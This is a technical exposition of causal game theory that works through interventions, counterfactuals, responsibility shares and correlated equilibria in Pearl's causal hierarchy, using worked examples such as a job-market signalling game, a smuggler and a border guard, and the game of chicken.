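A player can also gain by imposing a strategy on itself. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) treats a public commitment as an intervention on the player's own strategy that the other players know about when they choose theirs. In the duopoly, firm 1 could make such a commitment to an output of 6.

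The firm in the job-market game can also benefit from committing to a hiring policy. Without a commitment, its expected payoff is 0.5 in every equilibrium, because hiring everybody is always one of its best responses and yields 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. If the firm commits to hiring every graduate and 61% of non-graduates, a hard-working worker gets 4 by attending and 3.05 by staying away, so she attends. A lazy worker gets 3 by attending and 3.05 by staying away, so she doesn't. The firm then earns 1.5 from the hard-working half and loses 0.61 on the lazy half, for an expected payoff of 0.89.

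This hiring rule isn't part of any equilibrium either. All the non-graduates are now lazy, so the firm would prefer to reject them. But if workers expected this, lazy workers would go to university too, and a degree would no longer separate the two types. The firm gains only because it has committed to the rule and can't switch to a best response.

### Claims about every equilibrium

Even when a query has a set of answers instead of a single number, we can still make claims that hold in every equilibrium. We saw that the firm's payoff is 0.5 in every equilibrium, so we can predict it exactly without knowing which equilibrium the players are in.

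Post-policy interventions are the easiest to judge this way, because the players keep their strategies and we can compare payoffs in each equilibrium before and after the intervention. A compulsory place that the firm does not know about lowers the worker's expected payoff from 5 to at most 3.5 in equilibria where no one was attending, lowers it from 4 to 3.5 where some were, and leaves it at 3.5 where everyone was. It therefore does not benefit the worker in any equilibrium, and it harms her in some.

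We can't make this comparison when the players know about the intervention, because the changed game has its own equilibria and the model doesn't match them with the old ones. The known lottery gives the worker 4.25, which is better than 4 or 3.5 but worse than 5, so whether it helps her depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have been in.

Mishra and colleagues use a demanding test that avoids the problem. An intervention passes if the worst result in any equilibrium after it is at least as good as the best result in any equilibrium before it. They test an intervention that moves the game to "EffortVille", where everyone is hard-working and both players know it, and they measure the result by the worker's chance of getting a job. In EffortVille the firm hires any kind of applicant, so the worker is certain to get the job in every equilibrium.

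In the original game, a worker is certain to get the job if no one attends or if everyone does. If only some attend, the firm hires all the graduates, who are a quarter of applicants, and 80% of the rest, so the chance of getting the job is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. (Mishra and colleagues give 0.9, which is the chance for a hard-working worker.) EffortVille therefore passes the test, but leaving the game unchanged would fail it because 0.85 is less than 1.

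EffortVille fails the same test for the worker's payoff. It still has equilibria in which everyone goes to university, because the firm would be unlikely to hire anyone without a degree. The worker gets 4 in these equilibria, compared with 5 in the best equilibrium of the original game. Mishra and colleagues also doubt that a policymaker could change how hard-working people are, though a government could tax or reward workers and firms.

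Hiding the degree from the firm, a more practical intervention that Mishra and colleagues consider, passes the test for both players' payoffs. It makes the firm's best strategy independent of the worker's. They don't work out the payoffs, but the calculation is short. The firm knows only the even odds, so it hires everybody. The worker then has no reason to attend, so she gets 5 and the firm gets 0.5. These are the only equilibrium payoffs in the new game, and neither player gets more in any equilibrium of the original game.

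If no equilibrium is consistent with the evidence, any claim about all such equilibria is trivially true. For example, if we observed a worker choosing by lottery, which no equilibrium here allows, we could "prove" both that she will get the job in every equilibrium consistent with the evidence and that she will not. We should therefore also check that at least one such equilibrium exists.

Some decisions need a single number. A worker who is offered a secret university place and wants to know her expected payoff gets little help from a range of −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues allow the modeller to put a probability distribution over the players' strategies, which would replace the range with an average. But the distribution has to come from outside the game, as does Dadgostari and Nazemi's rule for selecting an equilibrium.

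### Four basic interventions

We have now forced an action, replaced a strategy, changed the mix of workers and hidden information. Mishra and colleagues show that four basic operations are enough to build these and every other intervention on a causal game:

- Change how one of the original variables gets its value, including which variables it depends on.
- Change a mechanism variable, such as a player's strategy or the odds of being hard-working.
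- Add a new variable.
- Remove an existing variable.

Each of the four operations is provably a valid intervention, and any intervention is some combination of them. The proof of the second claim simply adds all the variables of the new game, removes all those of the old one and attaches the new rationality relations, so it doesn't give a short or natural description of any particular intervention.

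Their treatment of what players know is more useful. The original framework covers interventions that all players know about and interventions that none do. Mishra and colleagues let each player know about a different set of interventions. For instance, the worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that she doesn't know about.

To find the result, they change the game in stages. Each player chooses a strategy for the version of the game they know about, then keeps it through any later changes. Suppose some workers were attending university, and a scholarship now covers the whole cost, but only the workers know. The firm chooses its strategy before the scholarship is introduced, so it still hires every graduate and 80% of the others. Both types of worker then go to university, since a degree is free and guarantees them the job.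 The worker's expected payoff rises from 4 to 5. The firm still takes a degree as proof of hard work, although half the graduates are now lazy.

This procedure can take an impractical amount of computation in large games, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge. It also picks one rational outcome at random at each stage, so a single run can show that a claim fails in some equilibrium, but not that it holds in all of them.

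## A smuggler and a guard: counterfactuals when players randomise

Rung-three questions ask how something that has already happened, such as one worker's rejection or one search at a border, would have gone under different conditions. They are harder to answer in games because players in equilibrium often choose at random. Even if we know the odds of each choice, we may not know what a player who chose one way today would have done in a different situation.

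Consider an invented game. A smuggler crosses a border by a north road or a south road, with or without contraband in his car. A guard sees which road he takes but not what he carries, and decides whether to inspect him. The payoffs are as follows, with the smuggler's first:

| | Guard inspects | Guard lets him pass |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband | −1, +1 | +1, 0 |
| No contraband | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

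Suppose the smuggler tosses one fair coin to pick the road and another to decide whether to carry contraband, and the guard inspects him half the time on each road. If the smuggler carries contraband, he is as likely to lose 1 as to gain 1, so his average payoff is 0 on either road, the same as if he carries nothing. He has contraband half the time on each road, so an inspection is also worth 0 to the guard on average, the same as letting him pass. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

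In other equilibria, the smuggler favours one road. On any road he uses, he still carries contraband half the time and the guard still inspects him half the time. But if he never goes south, the guard's rule for the south road has no effect on her payoff, so she may plan to inspect there with any probability from 1/2 to 1. A lower probability would tempt him to go south.

Suppose both players make every choice with even odds. One day the smuggler carries contraband north and the guard inspects him. Would she have inspected him if he had gone south?

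### Three ways to inspect half the time

The guard's strategy gives the odds of an inspection on each road, but not how she produces them. Suppose she has a post on each road. She could get the same odds in at least three ways:

- **Separate coins.** Each morning, each post tosses its own coin to decide whether it will inspect that day.
- **A daily order.** The guard tosses one coin and orders both posts to inspect or both to let cars pass.
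- **A single patrol.** Only one patrol can carry out inspections, and the guard tosses a coin to decide which post it will stand at.

The table shows the chance of each plan for the day, followed by the answer to our question:

| | Both posts inspect | Only north | Only south | Neither | Chance of inspection if he had gone south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
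| Daily order | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Single patrol | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Pearl's three steps give the last column. The north post inspected the smuggler, so the plan was either "both" or "only north", and we update the probability of each. We then change his road to south and use these probabilities to work out how likely the south post is to inspect him. With separate coins the two plans are equally likely, so the answer is 1/2. Under a daily order the plan must have been "both", so the answer is 1. With a single patrol it must have been "only north", so the answer is 0.

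The difference would matter to the smuggler, who lost 1 by going north. If he had taken the same load south, he would have averaged 0 with separate coins, lost 1 again under a daily order, and gained 1 with a single patrol.

Yet we can't tell which arrangement the guard uses by watching the game, because each of the eight combinations of road, load and inspection occurs one day in eight under all three. An experiment doesn't help either. If we send the smuggler down a road of our choice, with or without contraband, the guard inspects him half the time under all three arrangements. Both players' expected payoffs depend only on the odds of inspection on each road, so the same strategies form an equilibrium in all three cases.

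The one-die and two-dice hospitals had the same problem, but nobody could have found out the missing fact there. Here we could find it by reading the guard's orders, or by sending a second car down the other road on the same day. The game doesn't include this information, though, because it has only one car and records only the inspection that car meets.

### Structural causal games

A model has to include the guard's coin tosses to answer such questions. Hammond and colleagues define a structural causal game as a causal game in which every variable has its own background variable, independent of the others, and is fully determined by its parents and that background variable. All the randomness therefore comes from the background variables.

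This applies to decisions too. A player's strategy becomes a fixed rule that determines the decision from what the player observes and the value of the background variable, which acts as the player's private coin. Whatever rules the players choose, the result must be a structural causal model.

In the smuggler game, the guard's background variable can hold her plan for the day, with one instruction for each post. She then follows the instruction for the road the smuggler takes. All three arrangements fit the definition. It requires the guard's background variable to be independent of the smuggler's, so they can't both use the same coin flip, but it allows the two instructions in the guard's plan to depend on each other.

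There are many more possibilities than these three. Let the chance of "both posts inspect" be any number x from 0 to 1/2. To keep the odds of inspection even on each road, "neither" must also have chance x, and "only north" and "only south" must each have chance 1/2 − x. The chance that the guard would have inspected the smuggler on the south road is then x divided by 1/2, or 2x, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

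Hammond and colleagues point out that this problem is general. Assuming that players choose best responses restricts the probabilities of their actions, but infinitely many combinations of fixed rules and background variables usually produce the same probabilities. The modeller must therefore add something to the game before it has definite counterfactuals.

### A convention for the players' coins

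Hammond and colleagues consider letting each player choose both the fixed rule and the distribution of the background variable. They reject this option because a strategy would then be a different kind of object from a strategy in the original game, and because interventions on strategies could change the background variables, which structural causal models do not allow.

They instead adopt a convention for cases where we know nothing about how a player randomises. It treats a player's random choices as independent in two ways:

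- **Across situations.** What the player chose in one situation tells us nothing about what the same strategy would have produced in another.
- **Across strategies.** What the player chose under one strategy tells us nothing about what a different strategy would have produced.

To build this into the model, they let a decision's background variable contain a separate random draw for every combination of strategy and situation. Each draw follows the probabilities the strategy assigns in that situation. The player's fixed rule is to look up the draw for the current strategy and situation and act on it. Averaging over the draws gives back the original strategy, and each random strategy corresponds to exactly one look-up rule, so the players face the same choices as before.

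A guard who inspects half the time then makes separate, independent draws for the north and south roads. An inspection in the north therefore doesn't change the probability of one in the south, and the answer is 1/2. This answer depends on the convention's assumption of independence, so it is wrong if the guard really issues a daily order.

Hammond and colleagues defend the convention because it fits the usual idea of a strategy in these diagrams, in which the player randomises afresh at each decision. They also note that many other constructions would satisfy their requirements. The convention is a reasonable default for a guard who decides when the car arrives, but it is less suitable for one who makes her plans in the morning.

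Independence across strategies has stranger consequences. Suppose the smuggler went north and the guard inspected him. If she had instead planned to inspect 60% of the time on the south road, while keeping her rule for the north road at 50%, the chance that she would still have inspected him falls to 1/2. Her strategy as a whole is different, so the convention uses a new draw for the north as well, even though we might expect the same outcome there because her rule for the north hasn't changed.

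The convention also leaves open which equilibrium the players are in. We assumed that every choice in the smuggler game has even odds. If we allow all the equilibria, the smuggler may always go north, and the guard may then inspect on the south road with any probability from 1/2 to 1. The full answer to our question is therefore that whole range, even with the convention.

Drawing the game as a tree, with a branch for each move, still requires such assumptions. Fox describes an existing method for answering counterfactual questions in trees. It updates the chances of moves before the changed move and restores the original chances of moves after it. Suppose the smuggler carried contraband north, and we ask whether he would have carried it if he had gone south. In a tree where he loads the car before he picks a road, the load stays the same and the answer is yes. In a tree where he picks the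 road first, a new coin toss decides the load and the answer is 1/2. The answers differ even though both trees describe the same play. Fox proposes putting all the chance moves at the top of the tree and letting players choose only fixed rules, much as in a structural causal game.

### Which equilibrium would have held?

So far the smuggler's change of road has been a post-policy intervention, which takes the guard by surprise. Players know about a pre-policy intervention in advance, and the changed game may have several equilibria. We then have to use what we know about the actual equilibrium to decide which of these could have held.

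Hammond and colleagues handle this with pairs of equilibria. Write π for an equilibrium of the actual game and π' for an equilibrium of the game after the intervention. Pearl's three steps become:

1. For each π that is consistent with the evidence, update the background variables on the evidence (abduction).
2. Apply the intervention and find the equilibria π' of the changed game (action).
3. For each allowed pair, compute the outcome under π', using the background variables as updated under π (prediction).

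For evidence z and an intervention I, the answer is the set

{ Σ_e P^π'(x_I | e) P^π(e | z) : (π, π') is an allowed pair }

where the sum runs over the values e of the background variables. The evidence comes from the actual world, so π determines what we learn from it. The imagined outcome depends on what the players would have done, so it uses π'. For a post-policy intervention, π' is always the same as π.

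For a pre-policy intervention, we have to say which pairs are allowed. The simplest rule, which Hammond and colleagues call the simplicity principle, is to solve the whole game again and allow any π' with any π. Using it can discard information we have. Take the two firms that must each adopt standard A or B, and suppose that both have settled on the strategy of adopting A. A third company makes accessories for whichever standard they use, and the two firms don't care what it does. What standard would they have used if a regulator had publicly banned the accessory maker? The ban gives them no reason to change, so the natural answer is A. But B is also an equilibrium when we solve the whole game again, so the rule allows B as an answer too.

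The alternative is the closest possible world principle, which keeps every strategy that the intervention doesn't affect. The two firms' strategies don't depend on the accessory maker's, so they stay at A. Fox gives a general procedure for deciding which strategies to keep. It first keeps every strategy that cannot be reached from the intervention by following the arrows between mechanism variables. It then goes through the rest in order, treating strategies that depend on each other as a group. It keeps a group's strategies if the intervention leaves that group's set of rational responses unchanged, and otherwise works them out again.

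Keeping what we can seems the better principle, because otherwise an irrelevant change could make us doubt what the players were already doing. Hammond and colleagues still use the simplicity principle in their examples because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on causal models with loops.

### The worker who stayed away

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their definition with two questions about the job-market game. In its equilibria, either no one goes to university, or half the hard-working workers go, or everyone goes.

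The first question is about a worker who did not go to university. What would her expected payoff have been if she had been forced to go, without the firm knowing? The evidence rules out the equilibria in which everyone attends, and the firm keeps its strategy, so there are two cases:

- If no one was attending, her staying away tells us nothing about her type. Her expected payoff is 5q − 1.5, as for any worker sent to university in secret, where q is the firm's chance of hiring a graduate and can be anything from 0 to 1.
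- If some were attending, only one in three workers who stayed away is hard-working. University costs her 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 on average. The firm hires every graduate, so her expected payoff is 5 − 5/3 = 10/3, or about 3.33.

The first case covers every value from −1.5 to 3.5, and the second falls within that range, so the answer is the whole interval.

The preprint by Hammond and colleagues gives 7/2 (3.5) as the only answer, and Fox's thesis repeats it. This doesn't affect the definition itself, but the equilibria they list give 7/2 only if no one was attending and the firm would have hired every graduate. The equilibrium in which some attend gives 7/2 only if we mistakenly skip the abduction step and treat the worker as equally likely to be hard-working or lazy.

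This interval also answers the rung-two question about a worker sent to university in secret. The rungs give different answers when we look at one equilibrium at a time. If some workers attend, the expected payoff at university is 4 for a worker we see there, 3.5 for a worker sent there regardless of type, and 10/3 for a worker who stayed away and whom we imagine there. These correspond to the hospital recovery rates of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.82. A quarter of workers attend in this equilibrium, and 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 10/3 = 3.5, so we could again calculate the counterfactual from the records and a trial.

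Further evidence can make a counterfactual more definite. Fox considers a lazy worker who did not go to university, and asks whether the firm would have hired her if she had. In the equilibria where no one attends, the firm might hire a graduate with any probability from 0 to 1, so the answer can be anything in that range. Now suppose we also know that the firm rejected her. As we saw earlier, a rejection rules out those equilibria, so the firm was hiring every graduate and would certainly have hired her if she had gone.

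This last answer does not depend on how the firm randomises. In every equilibrium of this game, the firm treats at least one of the two groups, graduates and non-graduates, without randomness, so its choices about the two groups cannot be correlated. The guard randomises on both roads, which is why her three arrangements give different answers.

Hammond and colleagues' second question is about strategies. If the worker's strategy is never to go to university, what would her expected payoff have been if her strategy had been always to go, and the firm had known? We learn nothing from her strategy about whether she is hard-working, so the answer is the same as for a compulsory place that the firm knows about. The firm would have hired her, and her expected payoff would have been 3.5. This time the printed answer of 7/2 is correct, and both principles for pairing equilibria lead to it.

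Neither question needs two different equilibria to do separate work, but a mixture of them does. Suppose a worker stayed away, and we ask what would have happened if the government had openly made university compulsory for everyone. The firm would have hired every graduate, as in the second question. But what we learn about the worker from her choice depends on the actual equilibrium, as in the first. If no one was attending, her expected payoff would have been 3.5, and if some were, it would have been 10/3. The answers to the three questions are:

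| What we know | What we suppose | Does the firm know? | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stayed away | She is forced to go | No | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| Her strategy is never to go | Her strategy is always to go | Yes | 3.5 |
| She stayed away | Everyone has to go | Yes | 10/3 or 3.5 |

### Dividing responsibility

People often ask rung-three questions to decide who is responsible. After two cars crash, we may ask whether they would still have crashed if one driver had braked.

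The question is easier to answer when nobody randomises and we know the background variables. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives the example of a car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detection system signals the obstacle to a driving assistant, which brakes. If we switch off either one, the car crashes, so each caused the safe outcome. The paper also shows that, under a standard definition by Joseph Halpern and Pearl, a group's choice of actions caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, with everyone else acting as the causal model prescribes.

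*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) proposes a way to determine how responsible each player is when chance is involved. It studies concurrent stochastic games, in which players act at the same time and their actions set the odds of what happens next.

In their main example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. When braking, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The cars crash unless at least one stops. Suppose neither brakes, so they crash.

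To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash would be if some of the cars kept their strategies and the others did their best to prevent it:

| Cars that keep their strategy of not braking | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

They then use the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a total among players. We start with neither car keeping its strategy, restore the strategies one at a time, and note how much each one raises the chance of a crash. A car's share is its average contribution over all possible orders. The first car's strategy raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.6 if we restore it first, and from 0.2 to 1 if we restore it second. Its share is the average of 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The second car contributes 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24.

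The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk the cars could have avoided. If both cars had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.12 and neither car could have lowered it, so both shares would be zero even if the cars had crashed.

Mu and Najib make strong assumptions about how the players randomise. They assume that each player's odds depend only on the current state of the game, not on its history. They also multiply the players' probabilities together, which treats their random choices as independent, so the model would not fit two cars that follow a shared signal.

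Mu and Najib make no assumption about how one player's choices in different situations are linked, because their calculation doesn't require one. It uses the players' strategies but does not update on the actions they actually took. So although Mu and Najib call their measure counterfactual, calculating it requires only knowledge from rung two.

We can see what this method leaves out by applying it to the smuggler game, with the seizure of contraband as the outcome. When both players choose with even odds, the chance of a seizure is 1/4. Either player could reduce it to zero, the smuggler by carrying nothing and the guard by never inspecting. Each player therefore gets a share of 1/8. These shares are the same under all three of the guard's arrangements, and on a day when the guard seizes contraband as on a day when the smuggler carries none.

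That may be what we want for judging the players' strategies. Mu and Najib don't claim to give a definitive account of responsibility, and they also use the measure to study players who choose strategies with their future responsibility in mind. But we can't use the measure to determine whether the smuggler's choice of road led to a particular seizure. He would have escaped by going south with a single patrol, but under a daily order the guard would have caught him on either road.

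## Two drivers at a crossing: which rung an equilibrium condition belongs to

In the game of chicken, two drivers approach a crossing, and each must either swerve or dare the other by driving on. The payoffs are as follows, with driver 1's first:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to dare if the other swerves and to swerve if the other dares, so the game has two Nash equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. In a third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, independently of the other. Daring against such a driver gives an expected payoff of 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Swerving gives 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2, which is also 14/3, so both drivers are willing to choose at random.

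They can do better with a signal that shows each driver only his own advice. Suppose it picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only driver 1 dares, or only driver 2 dares. If both obey, each gets 6, 2 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 5. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses this game and signal, and points out that no mixture of the Nash equilibria gives both drivers as much.

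To find out whether the drivers would obey, we have to compare what a driver gets with what he would get by acting differently. We can make that comparison on any of Pearl's three rungs, and the answer depends on which one we use.

### Daring and swerving on each rung

Suppose both drivers always obey the advice they receive, and an analyst has records of their actions and payoffs but not of the advice. The analyst wants to know whether driver 1 does better by daring or by swerving. Aumann doesn't use Pearl's hierarchy, so the following calculation is this report's own.

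On rung one, we compare the crossings where driver 1 dared with those where he swerved. Whenever he dared, driver 2 swerved, so driver 1 got 7. When driver 1 swerved, driver 2 was equally likely to swerve or dare, so driver 1 averaged (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

In the rung-two case, someone sets driver 1's action from outside, whatever his advice, and driver 2 doesn't know. Driver 2 still obeys the signal, so he swerves two-thirds of the time. Driver 1 then averages 2/3 × 7 = 14/3 if he is made to dare, and 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3 if he is made to swerve.

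On rung three, we take the crossings where driver 1 swerved and ask what he would have got by daring. His swerving shows that his advice was to swerve, so driver 2 was equally likely to do either. We change driver 1's action and leave driver 2's as it was. Driver 1 would have averaged (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, compared with the 4 he actually averaged. (As with the hospital's figure of 0.82, the analyst could also calculate the 3.5 from the records and a trial.)

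| Driver 1's average payoff | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Rung one: when we see him do it | 7 | 4 |
| Rung two: when someone makes him do it | 14/3 | 14/3 |
| Rung three: when he in fact swerved | 3.5 | 4 |

Daring looks much better in the records because it is a sign that driver 2 has been advised to swerve. A driver who mistook this difference for an effect of daring would dare at every crossing and average 14/3 instead of 5. Daring and swerving tie on rung two, so that comparison gives no reason to follow or ignore the advice. Only the comparison on rung three uses what a driver learns from his advice, and it shows that he should swerve when advised to. He should also follow advice to dare, since he then gets 7 and would have got 6 by swerving.

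In the Nash equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, all six numbers in the table would be 14/3. The drivers' choices are then independent, so one driver's action is no evidence about the other's. The numbers differ between rungs here only because the signal links the two choices.

### What each equilibrium concept compares

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the idea of a random device whose private information helps players coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium, every player wants to follow the device's advice as long as the others do. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review of the same title, also describe coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept that goes back to Moulin and Vial in 1978. In this version, each player chooses, before hearing any advice, either to commit to whatever the device recommends or to pick an action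 independently.

For two players, let A be one player's action and U his payoff. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the device recommends a to him and b to the other player, and let u(a, b) be his payoff when they take those actions.

For a coarse correlated equilibrium, following the device must be at least as good on average as any fixed action a':

Σ_a,b p(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ_a,b p(a, b) u(a', b)

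In Pearl's notation this is E[U] ≥ E[U | do(A = a')], where E stands for the average. The right-hand side involves an intervention, so the comparison belongs to rung two. At the crossing, the left-hand side is 5 and the right-hand side is 14/3 for both daring and swerving, so the condition holds. A Nash equilibrium must meet the same condition, and the players must also randomise independently.

For a correlated equilibrium, obeying must be at least as good as switching to a' after each piece of advice a that the player may receive:

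Σ_b p(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(a, b) u(a', b)

If we divide both sides by the probability of the advice a, each side becomes an average over the cases where the player received that advice. Since he obeys, these are also the cases where he does a. The condition is then E[U | A = a] ≥ E[U_{A=a'} | A = a], which is a rung-three comparison because we observe one action and suppose another. At the crossing, it requires 4 to be at least 3.5 and 7 to be at least 6.

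When a player has only two actions, the coarse condition and the stricter one always agree. A driver who always dares disobeys the advice only when it is to swerve, which happens at two-thirds of crossings. At those crossings he averages 0.5 less than an obedient driver, which accounts for the whole difference between the obedient driver's average of 5 and his own 14/3.

With three actions they can disagree. Forges and Ray give an example from Moulin and Vial with these payoffs:

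| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Suppose a device picks (top, left), (middle, centre) or (bottom, right) with equal probability. If both players commit to following it, player 1 averages (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. If he instead chose a fixed action in advance, he would average 8/3 from top, 8/3 from middle and 1 from bottom. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

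But suppose player 1 could hear the advice before deciding. If it were "bottom", he would know that player 2 was about to play right, and he would switch to top for a payoff of 4 instead of 2. The device therefore doesn't produce a correlated equilibrium. The rung-two average doesn't show this, because always playing top would gain him 2 when the advice is "bottom" but lose him 6 when it is "middle". The game's only correlated equilibrium is top and left, which gives each player 3. Both would be better off if they could commit in advance to following the device.

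### Adding the advice to the model

The rung-three comparison at the crossing uses driver 1's action as evidence of his advice. If the model has a separate variable R for the advice, we don't need to do this. We can ask for his average payoff if he dares when his advice is to swerve:

E[U | do(A = dare), R = swerve] = 3.5

This is a conditional intervention, which belongs to rung two. An experimenter could test it by taking drivers just advised to swerve and making a random half of them dare instead. The evidence and the imagined action no longer conflict, because the driver receives the advice before he acts and would have received it whatever he did.

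So the same comparison, with the same numbers, belongs to rung three in a model without the advice and to rung two in a model with it. Which rung correlated equilibrium belongs to depends on which variables the model contains.

Aumann's explanation favours the version with a separate variable. He asks how a player's choice could help him guess what the others will do, and answers that the player is relying on the information that led him to the choice. Aumann treats this information differently in his two papers. In an example from the 1974 paper that Forges and Ray retell, a device picks A, B or C with equal chances. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. Each then decides what to do. At our crossing, driver 1 could dare only on A and driver 2 only on C, which would give the same pattern of play as the signal. In the 1987 definition, each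 player learns only which action to take.

Aumann shows that both definitions allow the same patterns of play if we can choose what the players learn. But for a given set of information, the conditions can differ. Suppose driver 1 could read both drivers' advice. If both were advised to swerve, he would dare instead, because his payoff would be 7 rather than 6, so he would no longer follow his advice. We therefore have to condition on everything the player knows when he chooses, which may be more than his advice.

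Using driver 1's action in place of the advice also depends on his obedience. If he sometimes ignored the signal, the crossings where he swerved would no longer be exactly those where the signal was to swerve, and the two comparisons could give different results. The next section considers players whose own hunches, rather than a device, provide the private signals.

### Is a deviation an intervention?

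All these conditions assume that when a player switches from a to a', the other player still does b. A deviation is then a post-policy intervention, which takes the other player by surprise. Game theorists usually leave this assumption unstated, but some have examined it.

Aumann describes a game by a set of possible states of the world, each of which specifies what every player does. A player is rational in a state if no other action would give him a higher expected payoff given his information. Aumann proves that if all players are rational in every state, and their beliefs differ only because their information does, their play is a correlated equilibrium. No one has to install a signal, since differences in what the players know can coordinate their actions as a signal would.

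The state includes each player's choice, which may seem odd because it treats the choice as already settled. Aumann replies that the model describes the game as an outside observer sees it, without knowing what the players will choose, and that they remain free to choose anything. This reply doesn't explain how the players should work out what would happen if they chose differently. The states where driver 1 swerves contain no information about what driver 2 would do if driver 1 dared.

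Oliver Board added this information in 2006, as Bonanno explains in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. For each state and each action a player could take, the model specifies the closest state in which the player takes that action. To evaluate daring, driver 1 takes each state he thinks possible, finds the closest state where he dares, and looks at what driver 2 does there. He is causally rational if he doesn't expect any other action to give him a higher payoff than the one he chose.

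Nothing so far requires driver 2 to do the same thing in both states. The independence condition requires that, in every state the player thinks possible, the others would have acted the same way if he had chosen differently. Bonanno reports Board's main result, that this condition is necessary and sufficient for causal rationality to agree with Aumann's notion. In a structural causal model, the condition corresponds to having no arrow from one player's action to another's.

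The prisoner's dilemma shows what difference the condition makes. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. In Bonanno's version, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so with independence defecting is the only rational choice. But if player 1 believes that player 2 will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is causally rational.

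Rationality here depends on what a player believes about the effects of her action, even if that belief is wrong. In Bonanno's example, player 2 is a computer programmed to copy player 1's choice. Player 1 would do better to cooperate, but if she thinks she is facing an ordinary opponent who will defect whatever she does, defecting is rational.

Eduardo Zambrano proposes another test, which evaluates both actions using the beliefs the player would have after deviating. Bonanno shows the effect in a game like the crossing. Suppose driver 1 dares, although he believes that driver 2 is daring too. He expects 0 from daring and 2 from swerving, so he isn't rational in Aumann's sense. But suppose that if he had swerved, he would have believed that driver 2 was swerving. Given that belief, daring is worth 7 and swerving 6, so he passes Zambrano's test. Pearl's three steps don't allow this change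 of belief, because they use evidence from what actually happened to evaluate the imagined action.

### Can one choice be evidence about another?

Bonanno cites opposing views on whether a rational player must always accept independence. William Harper and Robert Stalnaker both regard it as part of what it means for players to choose separately. Wolfgang Spohn argues that two players' decisions may have a common cause, so a player can expect them to match without thinking that one affects the other. Bonanno adds that game theorists already accept this kind of reasoning about other people. In Aumann's example, a player who knows that two others went to the same business school may expect them to act alike without knowing what the school taught them. Bonanno concludes that a player who cooperates because she expects matching choices may hold far-fetched beliefs but isn't necessarily irrational.

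The business-school example supports cooperation less than it first appears to. The third player is making a prediction, which requires only rung one. To justify cooperating by its effects, player 1 must believe that changing her own action would change player 2's, and a common cause gives her no reason to believe that. The signal at the crossing is a common cause of both drivers' actions, yet driver 1 can ignore his advice without changing what driver 2 does. If a player insists that her decision would have been different only if its cause had been different too, she is treating her decision as evidence about its cause, whereas an intervention cuts an action off from its usual causes.

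Bonanno also suggests a way to model a choice without counterfactuals. Several philosophers have argued that people can't deliberate about a choice if they already know what they will choose. Before choosing, a player still has every option open and can think "if I leave at four, I will miss the traffic". She has to think about what would have happened if she had left at a different time only after she has chosen. We can avoid that counterfactual by judging her choice by the beliefs she held before making it. Timing therefore matters in much the same way as the advice variable. A player who is still deciding compares possible interventions given what she knows, while an observer who knows only what she chose has to imagine that she chose something else.

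### Players who can see through each other

Sometimes a deviation changes what others do. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who may partly reveal their intentions. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two firms that can cooperate or sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p. Each firm discusses its plans with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. If a firm learns that the other will sue, it sues as well.

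Suppose a firm expects the other to cooperate unless there is a leak. Cooperating gives it 0. Suing gives it r, but with probability ε it also suffers a countersuit, so its expected payoff is r − εp. It therefore does better by cooperating if

εp > r

For example, if the reward is 1 and a suit costs 20, a leak probability above 5% deters both firms from suing. Without leaks, suing would always be profitable.

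Leaks can also destroy cooperation, as we can see by adding them to the crossing. (This calculation is again the reference's own.) Suppose driver 1 is advised to swerve but decides to dare, and driver 2 notices in time with probability ε. If driver 2 was going to swerve, he still does, and driver 1 gets 7. If driver 2 was going to dare, he swerves when he notices, since 2 is better than 0. Driver 1's expected payoff from daring is then 3.5 + 3.5ε, which is more than the 4 from swerving if ε is above 1/7. The drivers would then stop obeying the signal, although obeying it gives them both 5.

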